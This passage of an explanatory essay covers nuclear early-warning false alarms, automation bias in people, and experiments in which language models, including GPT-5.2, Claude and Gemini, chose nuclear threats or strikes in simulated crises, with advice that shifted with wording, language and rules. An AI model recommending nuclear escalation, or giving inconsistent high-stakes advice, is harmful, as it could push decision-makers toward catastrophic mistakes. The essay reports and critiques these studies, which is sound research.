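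Officials disagreed about how close the alarms had come to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way near nuclear war in June 1980, and that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines. Borning, though a critic of launch on warning, agreed that the country was nowhere near firing in 1979 or 1980. He credited human judgement and the rule that an independent sensor must confirm an attack. But GAO thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

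The senators and Borning were probably right about these nights. The bombers stayed on the ground, nobody called a Missile Attack Conference, and only the president could have ordered a launch. An opinion article in Warrior Maven uses these facts to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated".

The public account was less reliable on how far up the chain of command the warnings went. After the November alarm, sources told the New York Times that it had not been urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. If Gates's story is about that night, the national security adviser was about to wake the president. Sagan was asking a broader question than whether these alarms nearly caused a war, since an organisation can stop every false warning it has met and still not understand its system well enough to stop the next one.

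Hart and Goldwater raised a problem that neither theory resolves. They described an "air of confusion" on 3 June after officers had decided the data were wrong, and asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack that followed stray data. Every alarm that officers rightly dismiss gives them another reason to doubt the next, even if it is real.

### Calm relations and missing data

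In 1979, tensions were low enough for officers to doubt the warning from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Calm relations probably also helped in 1995, but they cannot explain every case. The 1980 alarms came about half a year after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Petrov's came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The advisory board that later reviewed the 1983 war scare for the White House concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

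None of those alarms came during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the rules for judging warnings may change. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler explain, in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, that in a crisis one kind of sensor indicating an attack would be enough for a high-confidence warning. The loss of a sensor to a presumed attack would also count as an indication. Under that rule, the false alarm caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 would still have looked like a fault, because no sensor had detected anything. But a false signal from a single radar or satellite, like those of 1960 and 1983, might have been mistaken for an attack.

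Researchers now have less data than Sennott had. She noted in the late 1980s that the US government had stopped releasing the conference counts, and the Soviet Union had never published any. Bruce Blair wrote a study of command and launch on warning for Congress's technology office, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that the National Security Archive has not been able to locate it. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) reports that the Pentagon was still blacking out parts of its records on the 1980 alarms. Without current figures on how many alarms occur and how long officers take to resolve them, nobody outside government can update Sennott's estimate.

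## How people and AI models judge under time pressure

Officers recognised each of the major false warnings in time, but there were too few cases to show how reliably people check a machine. Psychologists have tested the same kind of judgement on many more people. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept what a machine reports and miss what it leaves out.

### Experiments on automation bias

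In 1998 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator whose automated aids sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the problems that the aids did not flag. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. About two-thirds of them later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared. An officer with a similar false memory could defeat dual phenomenology, which depends on knowing whether a second sensor has confirmed an attack.

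A year later Linda Skitka and colleagues compared students who monitored instruments with and without an automated aid. When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for the students without it.

The best recent evidence on soldiers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI program or a human analyst then gave advice, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answers.

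In the easier trials, the picture showed enough for a correct identification. When the AI was wrong in these trials, cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's about 8.3% of the time and the public about 18.2%, after adjusting for skill at the task, experience of AI and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Looking at still pictures for course credit is also very different from responding to an alert at night. The experiment could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no alert, which was the main problem in Skitka's study.

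Cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6%). The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust. An officer who hears that a nuclear warning program has passed extensive tests is in a similar position, because nobody can have tested it on a real attack.

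The same experiment seems to show that people also distrust machines too much, since both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy trials each, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

Kahn and colleagues' table counts 516 trials, nearly all of them, so it probably includes cadets who were right from the start, received advice that agreed with them and had nothing to change. The researchers warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

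A review of earlier research found that people make more of these mistakes with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. American officers in the early 1980s dealt with alarms every week, so they had good reason to stay sceptical. A much better system might produce one false alarm in an officer's career, and the officer on duty would have no experience of doubting the system.

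### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect a target, classify it and fire at it while a crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile diving at the battery's radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed and that the computer's definition of such missiles was too broad. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

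Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was still set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the crew obeyed, and its missiles destroyed an American F/A-18. The commanders had added this human step after the first accident, but the people involved did not understand what it would do.

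The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that Patriot crews had learned to trust the software, a habit better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were fighting. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board put the possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The imbalance is more extreme in nuclear warning, where there have been thousands of alarms and no attacks.

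Crews can also make mistakes by disbelieving a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly narrower claim, that the system's data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. The crew was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time and expected an air attack.

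### Stress, fatigue and fitness

Marianne Frankenhaeuser, a Swedish psychologist who studied stress hormones, wrote about the human limits of nuclear crews in Gromyko and Hellman's *Breakthrough*. People perform best with moderate stimulation. A watch officer usually has far too little, but may suddenly have far too much when an alarm sounds. After hours of watching a quiet screen, the officer must then solve an unfamiliar problem within minutes, and may freeze.

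Fatigue makes it harder to judge well under time pressure. Petrov's alarm and the alarm on 3 June 1980 both came at night. In 2000 Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer reported that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

Some people in these jobs are unfit for them. According to figures the Pentagon gave Congress, the American armed forces removed 4,973 people from nuclear duties in 1977, about 4% of those who held them. Drug abuse accounted for 1,365 of the removals and alcohol for 256. Another 1,289 people had a physical or mental problem or had behaved erratically. The screening worked to some extent, but all of these people had passed it once and had been doing the job until someone noticed the problem.

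Nuclear forces guard against an unfit individual by requiring two people to act together. If one crew member in 25 were unfit and the pairs were random, both members would be unfit in one crew out of 625. But people who work together share habits. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, about half of those there, over cheating on a monthly proficiency test. Some had passed the answers around and others had known about it.

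Leaders have the same weaknesses but go through no such screening. Einar Kringlen, a Norwegian psychiatrist, wrote in his chapter of *Breakthrough* that rational behaviour in a crisis is a myth. Frightened people tend to consider fewer options, cling to their first interpretation and look for agreement from those around them. Illness, exhaustion and drink can make this worse. On 11 October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the British prime minister asked to speak to President Nixon. Henry Kissinger told an aide to put the call off because Nixon was drunk. Two weeks later, Nixon's advisers put American forces on a worldwide alert, apparently while he was asleep.

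### Payne's simulated crises

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had early war-game results that were not reassuring, even though they don't get tired or drunk. In the 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, a few games ended in nuclear use. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

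Later experiments use newer models and allow nuclear weapons from the start. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 329 turns in all.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a hidden value. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration had a value of 125, a strike on a military target 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

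At least one side reached 450 or more in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model got that far in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Nuclear use (450 or more) | Threat against cities (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

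King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure of 95% for two different results. In the headline, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and further down it is the share of games with nuclear use. The second figure may be slightly too high, because every action valued above 450 counts as "use", including those at 850 and 950, which are only threats. Payne notes that players made such threats three times before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon.

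All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the game, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were lesser actions that escalated this way.

Time pressure seemed to make a large difference. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of six appearances and usually lost. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it reached 450 in all eight appearances and won most of them. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and behave very differently in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have affected the model's behavior as much as the deadlines did.

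The rules rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would normally lose territory, so it is less surprising than Payne suggests that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player who attacked first could destroy the other side's cities and win without facing the retaliation that deters real governments.

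Some of the instructions also came close to recommending a nuclear strike. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the players read that the side that struck first would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Another test produced much lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, contains 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy. In the half that concerned a crisis or conflict, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

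The eight models, from American and Chinese developers, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

Jensen and colleagues combine nuclear threats and nuclear use in one headline figure, which ranged from 8% of the crisis answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

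The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a system once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

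The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five.

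No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether 8% or 23% is high. The format also left out much of what a real adviser might suggest. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the crisis questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the subjects tested, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or versions of them with conditions attached.

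### What the games measure

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent (2026), a researcher in Paris, tested nine models in a scenario where a nuclear strike was the winning move. Touchent told the models that they were advising one side in an academic game and that their leaders expected them to win. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of its answers.

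The same model thus took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis lasting up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis lasting up to 20 turns | 100% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move, no possible retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

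The units account for some of the difference, because a player in Payne's game had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2% chance of using one each turn would have done so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶), which is still far below 100%. Most of the variation must come from the rules and instructions, since the model was the same.

Touchent found that changing the language could change a model's behaviour under the same rules. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese, with the question still in English, gave a rate of 37%. Four of the nine models launched almost every time in every language. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because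 several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a looser game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players wrote their own moves and set their own aims, and they found ways out of the crisis even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets. The other explanation they consider is that models learn from a literature on nuclear strategy that covers coercion much more than backing down. They ran each version of the game only a few times, and accept that their results cannot show which explanation is right.

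Nobody can die in these games, which may also help explain the models' choices. It cannot be the whole explanation, because human players are in the same position. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the models, however, they had colleagues watching and careers to consider.

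These experiments are good evidence that a model's advice on nuclear questions depends heavily on how someone asks, and that one test cannot establish that a model is safe. They are not a reliable guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. The published results appear to cover only models released before mid-2026. There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision.

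The more likely danger is that a model influences the person who decides. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. The nuclear games tested models without people, while the West Point study tested people with advice about aircraft. An experiment could combine the two by giving officers a simulated nuclear alarm and a model's assessment of it, then measuring how often a wrong assessment changed their minds.

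### Why early warning is hard for machine learning

Recognising an attack in sensor data is a different task from advising a leader, and the programs suited to it are usually not language models. Engineers train such programs on labelled examples until they can sort new cases correctly. An early-warning program can be trained on many records of test launches, sunlit clouds, falling rocket parts and faulty equipment, but there are no records of a nuclear missile attack.

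This makes it easy for a useless program to look successful. One that always reported "no attack" would have made no mistakes in the whole nuclear age.

Even a good program would give mostly false warnings of an event this rare. Suppose that a real attack came once a century and that officers faced 144 serious alarms a year, the American average for 1977 to 1984. There would be 14,400 false alarms for each real attack. A program that recognised 99% of attacks and accepted only 1% of false alarms would almost certainly catch the one real attack, but it would also accept 144 false alarms, so less than 1% of its warnings would be right. For half its warnings to be right, it could accept only about one false alarm in 14,500.

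Engineers could at least try to measure that error, because the American system recorded 20,784 false indications in those eight years. If a program developed without that data rejected every one, engineers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about one in 7,000. They have no comparable way to measure how many real attacks the program would miss.

Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but the program then learns what the simulation's designers expect an attack to look like. Parnas had already pointed out how much they would have to guess. The program may also learn to recognise features of the simulation itself. The false alarm of November 1979 came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on such simulations might have accepted it with great confidence.

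### Could machines come to judge better?

Experts often do worse than simple rules, and machines may well come to outperform people in parts of this work. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the judgement of doctors, psychologists and other specialists with predictions from a formula. The formulas, which give the same answer at any time of day, were about 10% more accurate on average, and the specialists did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

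People under pressure can also overrule a machine that is right. In July 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system on one of them told its pilots to climb, while an overworked air traffic controller told them to descend. The pilots followed the controller and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Like the Vincennes, this case is a reason to be careful about assuming that a human should always make the final decision.

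In aviation and medicine, however, experts and machines get many similar cases and soon learn whether they were right. Some nuclear warning tasks are like that. Satellites observe many real rocket launches, in tests and in conventional wars, so engineers can check whether a program detects a launch and correctly predicts where the missile will land. They can also check whether it recognises broken equipment. In June 1980, a program might have spotted in a second or two the inconsistencies that officers took a few minutes to notice.

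Judging whether a real launch is the start of a nuclear war is much harder to test. A fair trial would mix archived alarms that the program's developers had never seen with simulated attacks that a separate team had designed to deceive both the officers and the program. Officers alone, the program alone and officers using the program would then judge the same cases within the same few minutes. The organisers would count the false alarms each accepted and the simulated attacks each missed, and repeat some cases to see whether the answers changed.

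Engineers could also run the program alongside a working warning system. It would record its assessment of each alarm before anyone knew the cause, and the officers on duty would not see that assessment. To be 95% confident that the program wrongly accepted fewer than one serious alarm in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 such alarms without an error. At 144 a year, that would take almost 21 years. Changes to the program or the sensors during that time would weaken the result.

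Such trials could show that a machine rejects false alarms better than tired officers do, which would be a good reason to let it challenge a warning. They would be weaker evidence that it would recognise a real attack, and so a much weaker reason to let it confirm one.

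## Whether the danger is technical or political

A program might reject false alarms better than any officer, but a government would need it only because it thought another government might attack. British submarines carry the same model of Trident missile as American submarines and could destroy most of the largest American cities, yet no American president has to worry about a British first strike. Many critics of launch on warning and Star Wars concluded from such contrasts that the danger comes from political conflict and that no device can remove it.

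### Wiesner and York on the arms race

Wiesner and York (1964) made this case as insiders in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a year after a treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later directed research and engineering at the Pentagon.

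They argued that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had declined. In the early 1950s, a Soviet attack with fission bombs would have caused millions of casualties in the United States. By the late 1950s, bombers carrying hydrogen bombs could have caused tens of millions, and by 1964 an attack could have caused about 100 million. The Soviet Union had also become stronger and less secure.

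In 1964, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York wrote that both sides in the nuclear arms race were gaining military power while losing national security. In their professional judgement, this dilemma "has no technical solution", and governments that looked for one only in science and technology would make things worse. Garrett Hardin quoted this conclusion in *The tragedy of the commons* (1968), his essay on population and shared resources. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values.

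Much of their evidence was about defence. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down about 10% of the attackers on each raid was enough to win, because a bomber then delivered only about ten loads before it was lost. A missile defence that stopped 90% of the warheads would let through one-tenth of a warhead per missile. But one hydrogen bomb is enough for most targets, so an attacker with ten missiles for each target would still succeed. The defender's task had become roughly 100 times harder:

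10 loads per bomber ÷ 0.1 warheads per missile = 100

American defences had also repeatedly arrived too late. The computer-controlled Sage network, planned in the early 1950s, was meant to stop bombers, but by the time it was ready, Soviet missiles could have destroyed its unprotected control centres and cleared the way for the bombers. Nike-Zeus was meant to protect 50 to 70 cities from missiles, but once it looked feasible, the designers of offensive missiles invented decoys to defeat it, and the Pentagon abandoned it. Wiesner and York thought research on defences was the best way to encourage inventions that defeat them.

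This evidence shows that engineers had found no defence against a large attack, not that every device is useless. Wiesner and York themselves described several technical ways to ensure that enough missiles would survive an attack, including hardened silos and submarines. Their remedy was also partly technical. They wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, with inspections that would build enough confidence for disarmament. Such a treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

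Later writers used the word "political" more prominently. Scientific American summarised an article by York on missile defence as describing the futility of technological solutions to "what is essentially a political problem". Borning ended his 1987 article on military computers by writing that "the threat of nuclear war is a political problem". His doubts about the computers are a strong reason not to rely on machines alone, but they are not evidence that politics will succeed, because governments also make mistakes and have never been able to guarantee peace.

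### How fear shortens the time to decide

The political argument becomes more persuasive when it explains why governments reject safeguards that engineers already know how to build:

1. Each government thinks the other might attack, so it wants to be certain that it could retaliate.
2. More missiles, faster launching and better defences all help it to retaliate, but they would also help it to strike first. The other government cannot be sure which purpose they serve.
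3. The other government responds with faster or more accurate weapons, which leave both sides less time to judge a warning.
4. Some safeguards would restore that time, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. But they would slow retaliation and might tempt an attacker, so a frightened government will not adopt them alone.
5. The two governments could adopt them together, but each would have to trust the other to comply.

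The fear that makes a mistake dangerous therefore also makes mistakes harder to protect against. A calculation in Wiesner and York's article shows how caution can look like aggression. If each missile works 80% of the time, aiming one at a city gives an 80% chance of destroying it, and aiming two gives a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²). The planner adds the second missile in case the first malfunctions, but the enemy sees a force twice as large.

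The argument does not apply to every safeguard. A strong link that keeps a bomb from exploding in a fire does not help anyone strike first, and it does not slow retaliation much. The same is true of permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons even though the two countries were enemies.

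Submarines that an enemy cannot find are another exception, this time to the fourth step. As long as orders can reach them, a government can wait before retaliating without tempting anyone to attack.

### The political thesis of *Breakthrough*

The Soviet and Western contributors to Gromyko and Hellman wanted political change that went far beyond arms control. In the preface, the physicist Sergei Kapitza and the engineer Martin Hellman rejected a "technological fix", the idea that bigger and better gadgets could offer refuge from nuclear war. They compared technology to a computer's hardware and human thinking to its software, and argued that the thinking had fallen far behind. They also believed that a country could no longer make itself more secure by making its rival less secure.

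They also cited the West German amateur pilot who landed a small plane in central Moscow in May 1987 as evidence that seeking a perfect air and space defence was futile. This was a poor example, because Soviet radar had detected the plane and the failure lay largely in what officers did next.

Hellman's own chapter gives the best argument for such a large change. He compares relying on nuclear weapons to playing Russian roulette every day with a revolver that has 600 chambers and one bullet. The player has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and might survive for several years, but will certainly die if the game never ends. Adding chambers only delays the result. Hellman therefore thought that a freeze on nuclear weapons, or a cut from 50,000 to 25,000, would help but not be enough. He thought even abolishing them would not be enough, because countries at war could build them again,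 and that the only way to survive was to give up war.

The mathematics is correct if the annual risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), and it approaches zero as time goes on. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is about 14%. Partial measures can therefore be enough if governments keep adding to them, though Hellman is right that no single cut or treaty would be.

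The book also contains evidence that enemies can cooperate without changing how they think. In the trenches of the First World War, soldiers who had faced each other for a long time often stopped shooting at mealtimes, against their commanders' orders. They could do this without liking or understanding one another because they expected to meet again the next day, and each side held back as long as the other did.

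The next few years were a partial test of the book's thesis. The Cold War ended soon after the book appeared, and fear of nuclear war declined sharply. Yet in a preface to the 2001 online edition, Hellman wrote that the fundamental change in thinking the book called for had not happened, and that better relations had brought a new danger, complacency. If Hellman was right on both points, politics can greatly reduce the danger without that change, but the improvement may not last.

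### Weinberg's defence of the technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, meant the phrase "technological fix" as praise. He coined it in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) described it as a device that removes a social problem without changing people's attitudes, or at least makes the problem easier to solve. One of his examples was a safer car, which reduces deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to make millions of people drive more carefully.

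Weinberg's boldest example of a fix was the hydrogen bomb. Religious leaders had urged people to love their neighbours for centuries without ending war. He argued that the bomb appealed to the instinct for self-preservation and left no rational alternative to peace, even though it made no one more tolerant. If he had to choose, he would say weapons engineers had provided a more effective means to peace than religious leaders. He similarly admired the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes the project as his model of a fix because it defeated an enemy without relying on diplomacy.

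Weinberg admitted that the resulting peace was fragile. He called it "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts until something disturbs it enough. His reasons were that an aggressor still had a large advantage, and that the gap between rich and poor countries would eventually have to close for peace to last. He proposed technical remedies for both problems: civil defence for the first and cheap nuclear energy for the second.

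Wiesner and York had already argued that civil defence might make matters worse. They expected Soviet planners to treat a large American shelter programme as preparation for a first strike, and thought American planners would be remiss not to view a Soviet programme the same way. Fallout shelters would also create demand for stronger blast shelters, and then for shelters where people lived and worked, because a 15-minute warning would not leave enough time to get inside. Weinberg's argument assumed that the main danger was an irresponsible leader whom shelters might deter, but if the main danger was mutual fear, shelters could increase it.

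Weinberg expected nuclear energy to reduce quarrels over resources. He estimated that for $4 billion a year, the United States could build enough desalination plants to grow food for ten million more people each year. He also thought Arab states would have less reason to attack Israel's water project on the Jordan River if Israel had a desalination plant in reserve. Israel now gets much of its drinking water from the sea, though not from nuclear plants, and it supplies water to Jordan. This has eased one dispute, but the wider conflict has continued because it was never mainly about water.

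Weinberg agreed with his critics that technological fixes are often temporary and create new problems, and that technology "will never replace social engineering". But he thought it could allow time for slower social change. The bomb may have allowed decades, since the nuclear powers have not fought a large war directly with one another. The missiles that later carried it cut the time for deciding whether to retaliate to minutes, which made a war by mistake possible even when both governments wanted peace.

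### Stability between enemies

Arms controllers aimed for less than an end to war or a perfect defence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither may want to shoot, but each may fear that the other will shoot out of fear. Schelling thought two nuclear powers could get into the same position, and that they could do a great deal about it while remaining enemies.

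His reasoning can be put as a simple calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that a country would lose 100 units in a war that its enemy started and 80 in one that it started itself, because its first strike would destroy some of the enemy's missiles. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100 × *p*. A leader who thought only about these losses would strike first if:

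100 × *p* > 80, or *p* > 80%

Making each side's missiles harder to destroy would raise the loss from striking first. If that loss were 99, the leader would strike only if he was more than 99% sure that an attack was coming. A false warning would then have to be far more convincing to start a war, even if the two countries disliked each other as much as ever. Better relations would instead lower *p*. The United States does not fear Britain's missiles because good relations between the two countries keep *p* low.

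By the same calculation, shelters could make a first strike more likely, because they would save more lives from the weakened retaliation that follows one than from a full surprise attack. If they cut the retaliation loss from 80 to 60 and the surprise-attack loss from 100 to 90, the leader would strike first when the chance of an enemy attack passed 67%, instead of 80%. Schelling therefore wanted measures against surprise attack to protect the weapons before the people, since the aim was to make a first strike pointless.

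Wiesner belonged to both schools of thought. He wrote the foreword to *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the academic journal *Daedalus* to which Edward Teller, Herman Kahn and Henry Kissinger also contributed. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that technology would never make a country safe from nuclear attack and that some technologies made an attack less likely.

Satellites and computers made cooperation between enemies easier. Before reconnaissance satellites, the Soviet Union had rejected many inspection proposals as spying. From the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos and submarines without permission, and in 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites that checked their first strategic arms treaties. Kapitza and Hellman rejected technological fixes but credited satellites with ending much military secrecy. Borning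 considered computers essential for checking treaty compliance.

Satellite pictures can also alarm people. In 2021 private analysts used commercial satellite pictures to find more than 200 missile silos under construction in China. China had not agreed to any limits that the pictures could help verify, so the discovery added to American demands for a larger arsenal.

The other device was the hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Its first important use was in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. In an account in Gromyko and Hellman's book, Robert McNamara recalled being told at about 7.15 one morning that the Soviet premier wanted to communicate with President Johnson. Johnson, still sleepy, asked what he should say, and McNamara suggested telling the premier that Johnson would be down in 20 minutes. The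 editors observed that this would have been too long if missiles had been on their way. But the line was fast enough for two governments trying to avoid being drawn into a regional war.

War plans could make the hotline useless in a nuclear war. Borning points out that in the 1980s it ran between the Pentagon and the Kremlin, neither of which was protected against nuclear attack. Each country also planned to strike the other's leaders early in a war. Brent Scowcroft, the former national security adviser, called this "a real dilemma", because a limited war could end only if someone on the other side was alive to agree to stop.

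### Reagan's offer

President Reagan wanted to escape this balance of threats. In a speech in March 1983, he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. His moral argument was strong, because deterrence requires a government to threaten to kill millions of people who have no say in their leaders' decisions, and it has to keep working indefinitely. Reagan also acknowledged the main political objection, that defences combined with offensive weapons might look like part of an aggressive policy. He later offered to share the defensive technology with the Soviet Union.

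That offer required the Soviet Union to trust the United States, which the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine Star Wars research to the laboratory. He did not believe that the United States would share the defence, and told Reagan that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. Nobody had built the defence yet, and whether its software could have worked hardly mattered in that conversation.

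Supporters of Star Wars reply that it put useful pressure on a Soviet Union that could not afford to compete. It may have, but Gorbachev also had domestic reasons to want lower military spending, and historians disagree about how much difference Star Wars made. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any agreement on medium-range missiles be accompanied by limits on Star Wars. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on those missiles ten months later.

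### The record since 1987

| Year | Measure | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
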